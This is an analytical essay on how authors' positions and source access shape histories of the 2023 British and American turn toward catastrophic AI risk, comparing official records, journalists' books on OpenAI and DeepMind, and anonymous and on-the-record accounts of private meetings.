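# How author position and source access shape histories of AI policy

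## What happened in 2023 and five explanations of it

Much of the writing on the history of AI policy concerns a single episode. For about a decade, the British and American governments paid little attention to catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility that advanced systems cause mass death, loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Then, mostly between March and November 2023, both began to treat that risk as a matter of policy. People still disagree about what caused this change, the 2023 turn. Almost everyone who has written about its causes took part in the events, took money from someone who did, or relied on participants for information.

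An author's position (their job, funding, investments, loyalties and past statements) can affect which causes look important to them. Source access, meaning which people and papers an author could reach and on what conditions, limits what they could find out. Neither makes an account false. A funder may be right about the effects of its own grants, and a minister's aide may be the only person who remembers a meeting.

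### The record to the end of 2023

The main events are not in dispute. In April 2018 a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, published a long report on AI. *AI in the UK* (2018) described many hopes and fears about the technology as "out of kilter with reality" and its real risks as "far more mundane". It reported "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. It advised against AI-specific regulation at that stage, but proposed a global summit on norms for AI. Even the report's date needs checking, because the committee's House of Lords web page gives both 16 March and 16 April 2018; the April date is correct.

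In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, led the commission. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked for $40 billion for federal AI research. The dangers they described came from people using AI, above all China but also criminals and terrorists. The letter does not mention systems that escape human control.

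The British government went a little further that September. In a short passage near the end of its *National AI Strategy*, ministers said they took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those of the people it should serve. The last of ten actions in the governance chapter was to work with defence officials and researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

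OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree.

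British policy had not yet changed when the UK Government published its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023. Ministers planned no new legislation at first and left existing regulators in charge. The white paper mentions existential risk from AGI in a box about risk assessment, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a new central team to monitor.

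On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House summary listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the topics. Six days later the same three executives, but not Meta's leaders, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as signatories.

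*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, gives the most detailed account of what Britain did next. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. He also redirected towards safety a £100 million taskforce that ministers had first presented as a way to secure British capability in large models. The taskforce's new head, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, had signed the pause letter.

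On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order was broad. *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms* (Taylor, 2023) describes new reporting duties for some developers as well as changes to visas and federal research, and Ritchie and colleagues add discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In a 2024 letter, members of the US Senate nevertheless read the order as echoing concern about catastrophe, because it dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

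The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its declaration, which drew attention to the risks of "frontier" systems (the most capable ones), had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries in attendance, probably leaving out the host and the EU. On the second day the taskforce became a permanent body. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says this body would study everything from bias to loss of human control, which it calls "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

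The policy changes to be explained are therefore fairly limited, and an explanation that would lead us to expect strict regulation is too strong. By the end of 2023, American developers faced a reporting duty, and Britain had held a summit and set up a testing body, but neither country had a statute on frontier models. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak spoke of extinction but declined "to rush to regulate".

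### Five explanations

The most familiar explanation is that the technology let officials see what AI could do. Ritchie and colleagues give a version of it, in which ChatGPT could do many kinds of intellectual work, the public could try it, and its arrival sharpened doubts about a light-touch policy. The timing fits only loosely, because ministers still judged specific rules for such models premature in their white paper, published four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4. The release of a capable chatbot also doesn't by itself explain why attention turned to extinction rather than to copyright, fraud or jobs.

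Others credit the advocates who had spent years preparing people and ideas for a moment when governments would want them. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, represents this view, although it made only a modest claim for itself. In its response to the white paper, it welcomed the passage on existential risk and looked forward to advising the government on the new risk function. The pause letter is better evidence of preparation because it already proposed new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In May 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the general argument for acting early. He compared AI with pandemics before COVID-19 and called for institutions to be in place before the danger arrived. None of this shows that officials took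 their ideas from these groups.

A less flattering explanation is that the companies sought rules that suited them. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they should restrain. The public record shows that those three executives had access to Sunak, signed the extinction statement within a week of seeing him, and praised the new institute in the government's own press release. It does not establish their motives, since people who sincerely feared the technology would have done the same things. Ritchie and colleagues also record an objection from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, that rules for frontier models would centralise power. That objection concerns effects, so it could be sound whatever the companies wanted. The proposals of the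 time put their direct burden on a handful of leading developers, which counts against the crudest form of LeCun's charge, though large firms may still bear such a burden more easily than later rivals.

Another explanation is that donors influenced policy by funding staff. In October 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. On this account, the money put sympathetic people where decisions took shape, so who drafted the executive order bears directly on it. The claim is narrower than the one about advocates, since outside groups can persuade officials they have never paid. Showing that a donor paid for a staff member is also not enough to establish influence, because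 nobody may have listened to that person.

The last explanation is that officials weighed the matter and reached their own judgement. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) argued that Sunak "should also be taken at his word", partly because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. Sincere concern can coexist with personal motives, and Gill suggested in the same piece that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, may have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) mentioned speculation about a later job in Silicon Valley and left open whether it had crossed Sunak's mind.

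Several of these explanations could be true at once. A new model might prompt ministers to ask a question, advocates might have an answer ready, and companies might support that answer because it required little of them. Most of the disagreement is about how much each cause contributed.

### Why governments neglected the risk, and why they took it up

Accounts of 2023 often merge two questions: why governments did little about catastrophic risk for years, and why they then changed course within months. An answer to the second may not answer the first. For example, if companies lobbied for attention to the subject in 2023, that does not explain why officials gave it so little attention in 2018, when hardly anyone was lobbying them to ignore it.

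The table sets out what each explanation would most naturally imply about both periods. Its holders have not all spelled out both halves.

| Explanation | Why little happened before 2023 | Why policy changed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Systems were too weak to make the danger visible | ChatGPT and GPT-4 made it visible |
| Advocates | Their ideas had too few listeners in office | Their proposals were ready when officials wanted some |
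| Companies | Leading developers had little to gain from new rules | They pressed for rules they could live with |
| Donors | Few of the people they supported worked in government | More of those people had reached useful posts |
| Officials' judgement | Ministers and peers thought the risk remote | Ministers looked again and thought it less remote |

Britain's record from the earlier period rules out the simplest explanation, that nobody had told the politicians about superintelligence. The Lords committee took oral evidence from 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. Its members visited DeepMind, and in Cambridge they met academics from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the long-run risks of AI. The House of Lords report also cites Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on the history of AI forecasts. The peers had heard of superintelligence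 and chose to set it aside. That judgement may have rested on little evidence, because they relied on one written submission, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for their statement that AGI had made almost no progress.

American neglect of the control question looks different from British neglect. In London, a committee considered the risk and called it remote. In Washington, Schmidt and Work thought AI enormously important and wanted urgent action from the president down, but their commission focused on rivalry with China rather than on control. An explanation that works for Britain may therefore not work for the United States.

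The British strategy of 2021 included a sentence about non-aligned AGI more than a year before ChatGPT, which suggests that officials did not first notice the issue in 2023. Yet the white paper published eighteen months later still discussed it only in a box, so it was evidently easier to get the issue mentioned than to get a policy on it.

### Position, access and hindsight in practice

CSER's welcome for the white paper is a small example of author position. A research centre on existential risk gains standing, and possibly an advisory role, when a government takes up the subject. Its praise may be sincere, but readers can still expect it to notice the passage on existential risk first.

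The May meetings show why source access matters. Outsiders have the summaries that the two governments chose to publish, and a historian with only these cannot tell whether a missing topic never came up or was left out of the summary. The White House summary names all the participants, so it is good evidence of who attended, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody mentioned extinction.

Ritchie and colleagues' chapter is partly participant history, an account of events by someone who helped to bring them about. Markus Anderljung, one of its three authors, was the lead author of a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation", and the chapter describes how the idea of frontier AI spread, first with an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum and then in the new name of the British taskforce. Anderljung is well placed to know how the idea spread, but he also has an obvious reason to think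 that it mattered. The chapter does cite the idea's critics, which helps to balance the account.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable all along. The peers' phrase about fears out of kilter with reality is easier to mock after ChatGPT than it was in 2018, when even Martin Rees, an astronomer who had helped to found CSER, told the Lords seven months after the report that AI was "still at the baby stage" (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*). Not everyone agreed with the peers, and the day after the report came out, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) complained that the committee had brushed superintelligence aside, and invoked Stephen Hawking. Papers from the time are the best protection against hindsight bias, because their writers did not know what would happen next. Gill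 saw in October 2023 that the bias could also make the fears look unfounded, and that Sunak's legacy would suffer if people looking back decided that he had over-reacted.

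## Books written with and without a laboratory's cooperation

Official papers record what governments decided in 2023 but show little of the laboratory heads whom ministers were meeting. For accounts of these executives, historians depend on journalists, three of whom have written long books about two of the companies involved. *The Optimist* (2025), by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, written with his participation. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) also covers Altman and OpenAI, but the company declined to cooperate. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's portrait of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis.

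Hagey's and Hao's books both came out on 20 May 2025. They are the closest thing available to a controlled comparison of writing with and without access, although Hagey and Hao also differ in outlook and in what they set out to write.

### What a company can offer and withhold

Access journalism is reporting that depends on continued cooperation from the people it describes. A company may offer a reporter interviews, office visits, and introductions to people who would otherwise not reply, because it wants readers to hear its version of events. Even without the right to approve the text, the company can have some influence because it chooses which authors to help and can stop helping them.

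Some of what companies offer is modest. A reporter for Platformer, a technology newsletter, described a dinner at a San Francisco restaurant where Altman and other OpenAI executives answered questions from ten journalists. The dinner was on the record except for a few remarks over dessert. The reporter normally pays for such meals but found it awkward to do so this time, and gave $200 to a press charity instead.

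Hao's dealings with OpenAI show the exchange in more detail, though mostly from her side. In 2019 she spent three days inside the company for MIT Technology Review. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to, which struck her as odd for a non-profit that advertised its openness. Her 2020 profile described a secretive and competitive organisation. According to her Democracy Now! interview, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. She later learned that Altman had emailed staff about the article. He thought it was bad and would hurt fundraising, but advised against a public fight that would bring it more readers.

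When Hao began work on the book, OpenAI agreed to cooperate, and they discussed terms for almost six months. She described the talks in a Mashable interview, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). While she was negotiating with the press office, she hesitated to contact employees directly, and she later wondered whether the company had made the offer partly to limit how many people she approached. With time running out, she emailed employees anyway, and OpenAI withdrew. She suspects that the emails annoyed the company and that it had other authors to choose from. OpenAI's account may differ, but even an offer made in good faith would have held back her independent reporting while the talks lasted.

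Shortly before publication, Altman wrote on X that several books about OpenAI and himself were coming out and that "we only participated in two", Hagey's and a forthcoming one by Ashlee Vance. He said that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that Hagey and Vance were trying to. He did not name Hao, who told Big Think that she took the post as advice not to read her book and that it brought the book a lot of attention.

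The punishment failed in this case, but Hao already had a contract, a reputation and other sources. She told Cadwalladr that many publications rely on scoops to bring in readers and subscriptions, and that companies exploit this. That plausibly explains why a reporter on a weekly deadline might be more careful than an author with two years to write. Hao also has a reason to favour this explanation, since part of her standing comes from having worked without OpenAI's help.

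### Scenes and motives in Mallaby and Hagey

Mallaby is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. The council's *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* says that, besides his thirty hours with Hassabis, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis's rivals, academic mentors, business partners and estranged cofounder. In its advertisement for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Penguin claims "unprecedented access" over three years and hundreds of hours of interviews across all interviewees.

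For a historian, the most useful result of this access may be testimony from the time. Roughly five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. A book review of *The Infinity Machine* on the website GreaterWrong quotes the remark. The remark shows how Hassabis saw the competition in about April 2023 more reliably than an interview in 2026 could. He made it a few weeks before he met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, when he could not have known what either government would do.

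Access also affects whose feelings the reader learns about. The same reviewer quotes Mallaby on a meeting of DeepMind's safety board held at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him" by helping to found OpenAI. The reader learns that Hassabis was angry and why. Musk appears in the quoted passages as a bitter man whose bid for DeepMind had failed and who, if he could not build AI himself, "wanted nobody to do so". Mallaby may be right about Musk, but he tells the episode from Hassabis's point of view, and a biographer who had spent thirty hours with Musk would probably have told it from Musk's.

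Even the setting of interviews can influence a reader's judgement. In The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, a reviewer noticed that the interviews mostly seem to take place in a cosy pub near Hassabis's family home in North London, and thought the purpose was to contrast him with Musk and Altman. Hassabis may be as unpretentious as he seems there, but where he likes to be interviewed is little evidence of how he would use power. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Thirty hours of conversation are good evidence of how Hassabis explains himself, but weaker evidence of what he does when science and commercial advantage conflict.

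Long exposure to one person can also blur whose opinion is on the page. The GreaterWrong reviewer picked out a sentence saying that the race between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain the race among American companies. The reviewer disagreed with it and could not tell whether it expressed Mallaby's view or Hassabis's. The difference matters for a history of policy. A laboratory head's belief that competition with China left no choice is a fact about the laboratory head, and it is a convenient belief for someone in that position. The conclusion would carry more weight if an independent author had reached it after looking at both countries.

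The reviewer otherwise found the book careful, with a few small errors. In one, Mallaby refers to "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means the Future of Humanity Institute, a former university research centre. The Future of Life Institute is the campaigning group behind the pause letter, so anyone using the book to work out which advocates influenced whom could credit the wrong organisation.

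Digitopoly's *Book review* contains a more substantial complaint. The reviewer admired the portraits but thought Mallaby had left out public funders of science. In 2009 the US National Science Foundation gave half a million dollars to Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet project sped up the breakthrough in neural networks three years later. The reviewer adds that the British equivalent, UK Research and Innovation, gave Hassabis nothing, but that body dates only from 2018, so the complaint must concern its predecessors. An author who relies mainly on founders and investors can easily miss the state's earlier role as a funder, so governments seem to enter the story only when they start to talk about regulation.

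Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* recounts that Hagey's book grew out of a profile she and Berber Jin published in the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2023. W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist* mentions more than 200 interviews, while the blurb reproduced in OPEX Society's *The Optimist* mentions more than 250, with Altman's family, friends, teachers, colleagues and investors, plus hours with Altman himself. Neither figure shows how many of these people had worked at OpenAI or had fallen out with him.

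The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a joint review of Hagey and Hao, calls Hagey's book "what could be called the authorised version", but the book is not flattering. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists some of Hagey's findings. Much of the senior management at Loopt, Altman's first company, complained to the board that he sometimes said things that were not true. The attempt to remove him from OpenAI in November 2023 began with two of his own executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, rather than with the independent directors, as most people had assumed. Book Marks' *The Optimist*, a digest of reviews, quotes Tim Wu's verdict in the New York Times: "No hagiography".

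The Transformer reviewer did see a drawback to cooperation, but a smaller one. On the scandal over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, Hagey was "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", whereas Hao treated the affair as another case of Altman lying. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, liked *The Optimist* much less and complained that it gives no insight into Altman's inner world. That fault is surprising because Hagey spent hours with Altman, and it suggests that a practised interviewee can talk at length while revealing little.

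### Who talks when the company will not

Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, around 90 of them from OpenAI. Those are large numbers for a book the company would not help with, but readers can't tell from them how representative the interviewees were.

Many of the current and former employees she approached had liked the 2020 profile that so displeased the company's leaders. She told Democracy Now! that they wanted to speak to her because they expected her to look behind the executives' mythology. That made them valuable sources, but also a selected group. People who think a critical article was fair are more likely to answer its author's emails than people who think it was unfair, and contented staff have an extra reason to stay silent when their employer has refused to cooperate. Former employees and opponents of the leadership will therefore tend to be over-represented.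 Ninety interviews selected in this way are not much better than thirty, because more people of the same kind do not correct the imbalance.

Hagey's book provides a check on Hao's. The Transformer reviewer found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often expands on it. Because Hagey had Altman's help and Hao had his disapproval, their likely biases run in opposite directions, so their agreement means more than it would if both had relied on OpenAI's press office or on its enemies. The books may be less independent than they look, since some of the same people may have spoken to both authors. Even so, on the main facts of Altman's conduct inside OpenAI, the refusal of access seems to have changed the tone of Hao's account more than its content.

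The Transformer reviewer thought that the two books together finally explained why the board had dismissed Altman. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, an investigative reporter, praised both authors but said there had still been no definitive understanding of the actual proof behind the allegations. Farrow has an interest in stressing gaps that his own work might fill, but his distinction between allegations and proof is fair. Two books can agree on what Altman's colleagues alleged without showing the reader the documents those colleagues relied on.

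Hao first thought that talk of utopia and extinction was mostly sales rhetoric. After speaking to people whose voices shook as they described AI killing everyone, she concluded that many of them meant it. She still believes that such talk serves the companies by making their technology look all-powerful and their control of it necessary. But because she is a critic of the industry and expected to find otherwise, her report that the fear is often sincere is stronger evidence than an employee's would be. It weakens the idea that the extinction warnings of 2023 were simply a lobbying tactic.

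Hao's own views probably affect the book more than the lack of access does. The Transformer reviewer called the reporting exemplary but the arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy", objecting that Hao dismisses artificial general intelligence because nobody can define intelligence neatly, rejects catastrophic risk as speculative, and repeatedly compares the industry with slavery and colonialism. The reviewer evidently takes catastrophic risk seriously and so isn't neutral on that subject. The objection is still relevant to 2023, because an author who thinks the danger is imaginary needs another reason for governments' interest in it, and persuasion by self-interested companies is the obvious candidate.

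### The data-centre water error

The clearest mistake in any of the three books had nothing to do with access to OpenAI. In a chapter on AI's environmental impact, Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, DC, calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that her figures left each resident about 0.2 litres of water a day, far less than a person needs to drink.

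Hao had set out her calculation in an endnote, so it was easy to follow. According to Google's filing, the data centre could use 169 litres of water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. She divided this by 5,097,946, which she took to be the town's consumption in litres in 2019, and got 1,045. But the town's figure was in cubic metres, so her result was 1,000 times too high.

Hao (2025) published a correction in December 2025, with an image of the Chilean government document that had given her the wrong unit, "litros de agua". She thanked Masley and accepted that checking whether the number was plausible would have prevented the error. With the right unit, the residents used 5,097,946,720 litres, or a believable 159 litres each per day, and the ratio of the data centre's potential use to theirs falls from 1,045 to 1.045. The corrected sentence says the data centre could use more water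 than the entire population of Cerrillos.

She also corrected a second passage in the same post, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated how much water would be withdrawn, and most of that returns to its source after use in power stations. Their estimate for consumption was about a tenth as large.

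Part of the dispute remains open. The 169 litres a second was the most Google would be allowed to draw, and Masley pointed to a Google site in Oregon with the same limit that used about a fifth of it. On that basis, the Chilean data centre would have used roughly a fifth as much water as the town. Hao replied that experts have not agreed on any such discount, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Masley's post also contains an arithmetic error, giving 3.8 million litres a day as 1.767 billion a year when it is about 1.39 billion, but this hardly affects the argument. The real figure will probably never be known, because Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer, as Molly Taft reported for WIRED (2025).

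Taft also noted that an industry coalition had shared one of Masley's posts, and that Masley denies taking money from industry. Masley's sympathies may explain why he looked at the number, but they don't affect whether he was right, because anyone can repeat the division. The error had stood for six months, through almost a thousand Amazon reviews and at least one interview in which Hao repeated it, and apparently no one checked the arithmetic until a reader who doubted the conclusion did. The faulty unit came from an official paper, so the episode also shows that documents aren't automatically more reliable than people. The episode has less bearing on Hao's chapters on OpenAI, which rest largely on interviews and which Hagey's reporting supports.

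### Accurate facts and the wrong meaning

A book can also mislead when its facts are correct. The best-known test of this concerns Bob Woodward, the Washington Post's Watergate reporter, who has written many books from long private interviews with powerful people. In 1984 he published *Wired*, a biography of the comedian John Belushi. About twenty years later, Tanner Colby worked with Belushi's widow on a new biography and interviewed many of the same people. Colby wrote in Slate in 2013 that whenever he thought he had caught Woodward in an error, he looked up the passage and found that the events had happened more or less as Woodward described them. Colby thought Woodward had instead got their meaning wrong.

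One of Colby's examples is a cafeteria scene in the film *Animal House*. Woodward and Colby's sources agree that the director, John Landis, called out instructions from beside the camera. Woodward presented this as a sign that Belushi was lazy and undisciplined, while Colby's sources remembered a largely improvised performance, done in a single take, that showed how good Belushi was.

Colby was working with a widow who disliked Woodward's book, so he was not neutral. His comparison is still useful because he went back to the original witnesses. It suggests that ordinary fact-checking would miss the most serious fault in a book of this kind. A checker could confirm that Hassabis was in the pub, that Sunak met three chief executives, and that Altman told senators he welcomed regulation, without learning whether any of these things mattered in the way the author implies.

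Joan Didion had criticised Woodward more broadly in the New York Review of Books in 1996, for reporting events as his sources presented them without asking what the events meant or why the sources were telling him about them. On this view, an author's restraint leaves the interpretation to whoever gave the interview. A reasonable reply is that an author who interprets little preserves testimony that would otherwise be lost, and later historians can compare it with other evidence and interpret it themselves. That defence works best when readers can tell who supplied each scene, which Woodward's readers often cannot. It applies better to Mallaby's dated quotation about tanks on the lawn than to the sentence about China, which could have come from anyone.

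### What the three authors imply about governments

All three books are mainly about companies, and governments appear mostly when company leaders visit them. The books are therefore of limited use for explaining why officials took up catastrophic risk in 2023, and of even less use for explaining why they had neglected it before.

Hagey's most relevant evidence comes from long before ChatGPT. When people worried about privacy at Loopt, which let users share their location, Altman talked openly about the dangers and presented his company as the careful one. He took this approach to Washington, where, Hagey writes, the idea was to suggest that lawmakers could regulate the industry now and that Loopt could help them decide how. The Transformer reviewer found the resemblance to OpenAI's later lobbying striking. The story is more credible because it appears in a book that Altman cooperated with.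 It makes it more likely that his 2023 testimony was partly calculated, though it isn't evidence of whether the senators were persuaded.

Hao goes further, telling Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, he directed them to rogue systems that did not yet exist, and "all the senators shifted" from current regulation to future regulation. This is too strong, because American policy still addressed present harms. The executive order that followed in October also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The words she gives Altman in the interview read as her summary of his testimony, not as a quotation. Later in the interview, she said that a 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws came too soon after Altman's next Senate appearance to be a coincidence, but admitted that she had not reported on how it got into the bill. Her sources were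 strongest inside OpenAI, and she was inferring influence in Congress from timing, as an outsider would.

Mallaby seems to give governments little prominence. The chapter titles listed in the ECU Library Catalog (2026), though only a rough guide to the book's contents, name Google and the investor Peter Thiel but no government. In the Brunswick Review interview *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby said the idea for the Bletchley Park summit came from Hassabis. He added that Hassabis would be happy for governments to regulate every laboratory but does not want to restrain his own while competitors get ahead.

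Mallaby's claim that Hassabis suggested the 2023 summit to Sunak would be important if true, and Mallaby was unusually well placed to find out. But his likeliest source is Hassabis or someone close to him, and the claim makes Hassabis look good. Mallaby also called the summit the first public policy response to ChatGPT, although President Biden had signed his executive order two days before it opened. The general idea was not new either, since the House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in 2018. Its members had also visited DeepMind, so contact with the laboratory had not been enough to change minds five years earlier. If Hassabis did suggest the summit, we still need to know why Sunak was ready to accept the idea.

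A TIME article, reproduced by Magzter, gives Sunak a more active part in what was evidently the Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023. In this account, after some polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, and he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. This does not contradict Mallaby, because Hassabis could have proposed the summit earlier, but it seems less likely that the executives brought the subject to a passive prime minister. The article also reports that Sunak asked why the executives had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until six days after the meeting. Perhaps they had already signed and Sunak had heard about it. Otherwise TIME's sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, had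 the order of events wrong.

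## Anonymous sources and accounts of private meetings

The two unnamed people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting presumably spoke to TIME on terms they had agreed with the reporter. Much of what outsiders know about private meetings on AI depends on such agreements. The common terms have names, but officials and reporters sometimes disagree about what those names mean.

When a source speaks on the record, the reporter may publish the source's words and name. On background, the reporter may use what the source says but not the name, and the two agree on a description such as "a White House official". On deep background, the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone. Woodward has done many of his interviews on deep background. If a conversation is off the record, the reporter may not publish it, though many reporters will try to get the same information from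 somebody else.

### What readers lose

Some officials ask for anonymity because their superiors have not allowed them to speak. Others want to float an idea that the government can later disown, or to damage a rival. Company staff can lose their jobs for talking, and former staff may have signed non-disclosure agreements, as many did at OpenAI.

Large newsrooms generally accept anonymous information only if it is important and the reporter cannot get it on the record. They expect the source to be in a position to know, an editor to learn who the source is, and the article to give readers a reason for the anonymity. These reasons often explain little. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), about a meeting between the White House chief of staff and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, an official "requested anonymity to discuss the planned meeting", which tells readers almost nothing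 about why anonymity was needed. The official said the administration was engaging with AI laboratories about their models and software security, which a press secretary could have said openly.

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest when the author is named. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discloses at the top that its columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic. If someone else's article had cited the columnist as "a person familiar with the company", readers would not have known to allow for the conflict.

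Readers also cannot tell whether anonymous accounts that seem to confirm one another have a shared origin, meaning that they all go back to a single source. Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, cited "five people familiar with the matter" for the news that the Trump administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to a meeting. The five may have worked for the government or for the companies, and all of them may have seen the same invitation. A shared origin hardly matters here, because the invitation itself would be the best evidence. It would matter much more if five people had described the president's private opinion of the framework and four of them had heard it from the fifth. Readers have to trust that the reporter asked each source how they knew.

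### The Washington meetings of May 2024

People who speak on the record create a similar problem when they quote officials without naming them. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has talked at length about meetings with the Biden administration in the spring of 2024. They took place about six months after Biden signed the executive order on AI, so they can't explain why he signed it. Critics cite them as evidence that the administration really wanted a few obedient companies sheltered from competition.

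The best-known version comes from December 2024, when Andreessen spoke to Bari Weiss on her podcast *Honestly*. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration*, he said that officials had told him "flat out" not to fund AI startups. He said they foresaw "two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that the government would protect those companies from competition and dictate what they did. He said he was paraphrasing in this passage, which contains the often-repeated phrase "government cocoon". He recalled objecting that the mathematics of AI was already public, and said officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to this mathematics if it decided it needed to.

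Andreessen had told the physics story before, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast he and Horowitz posted on 16 July 2024 (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). He introduced the officials' reply as "verbatim". Fortune (2024) quotes it: the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets, and "we’re absolutely capable of doing that again for AI". His December wording differs, so at least one version is not verbatim, but the substance barely changed. The July account is also more reliable than a memory from years later, because he gave it only about two months after the meetings.

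Horowitz told a milder version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), an interview recorded that February. He remembered raising the point about mathematics himself, and a single official answering, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioning nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official was responding to a challenge about what a government could do, not announcing a plan to do it. His account makes it more likely that the exchange took place, but he is not an independent witness. He and Andreessen run the same firm and had already told the story together in public, and the interviewer began by summarising it for him.

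The claim about two or three companies changed more. In July, Andreessen said the executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil exporters. He inferred this from the order and wondered whether officials intended it, asking, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary from 2026, quotes Horowitz complaining on the same podcast that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about the market, and many people who didn't want that outcome also expected it because large models are expensive.

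By November, Andreessen was describing the forecast as a decision. *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that finds him credible, quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials would not permit startups to succeed. If he had heard this in May, he would not have needed to ask in July whether the officials understood what they were doing. He may have mentioned it elsewhere in the ninety-minute July recording, or held back because he still had to deal with the administration. But he had just endorsed Trump and was explaining why, so he had good reason to use his strongest material.

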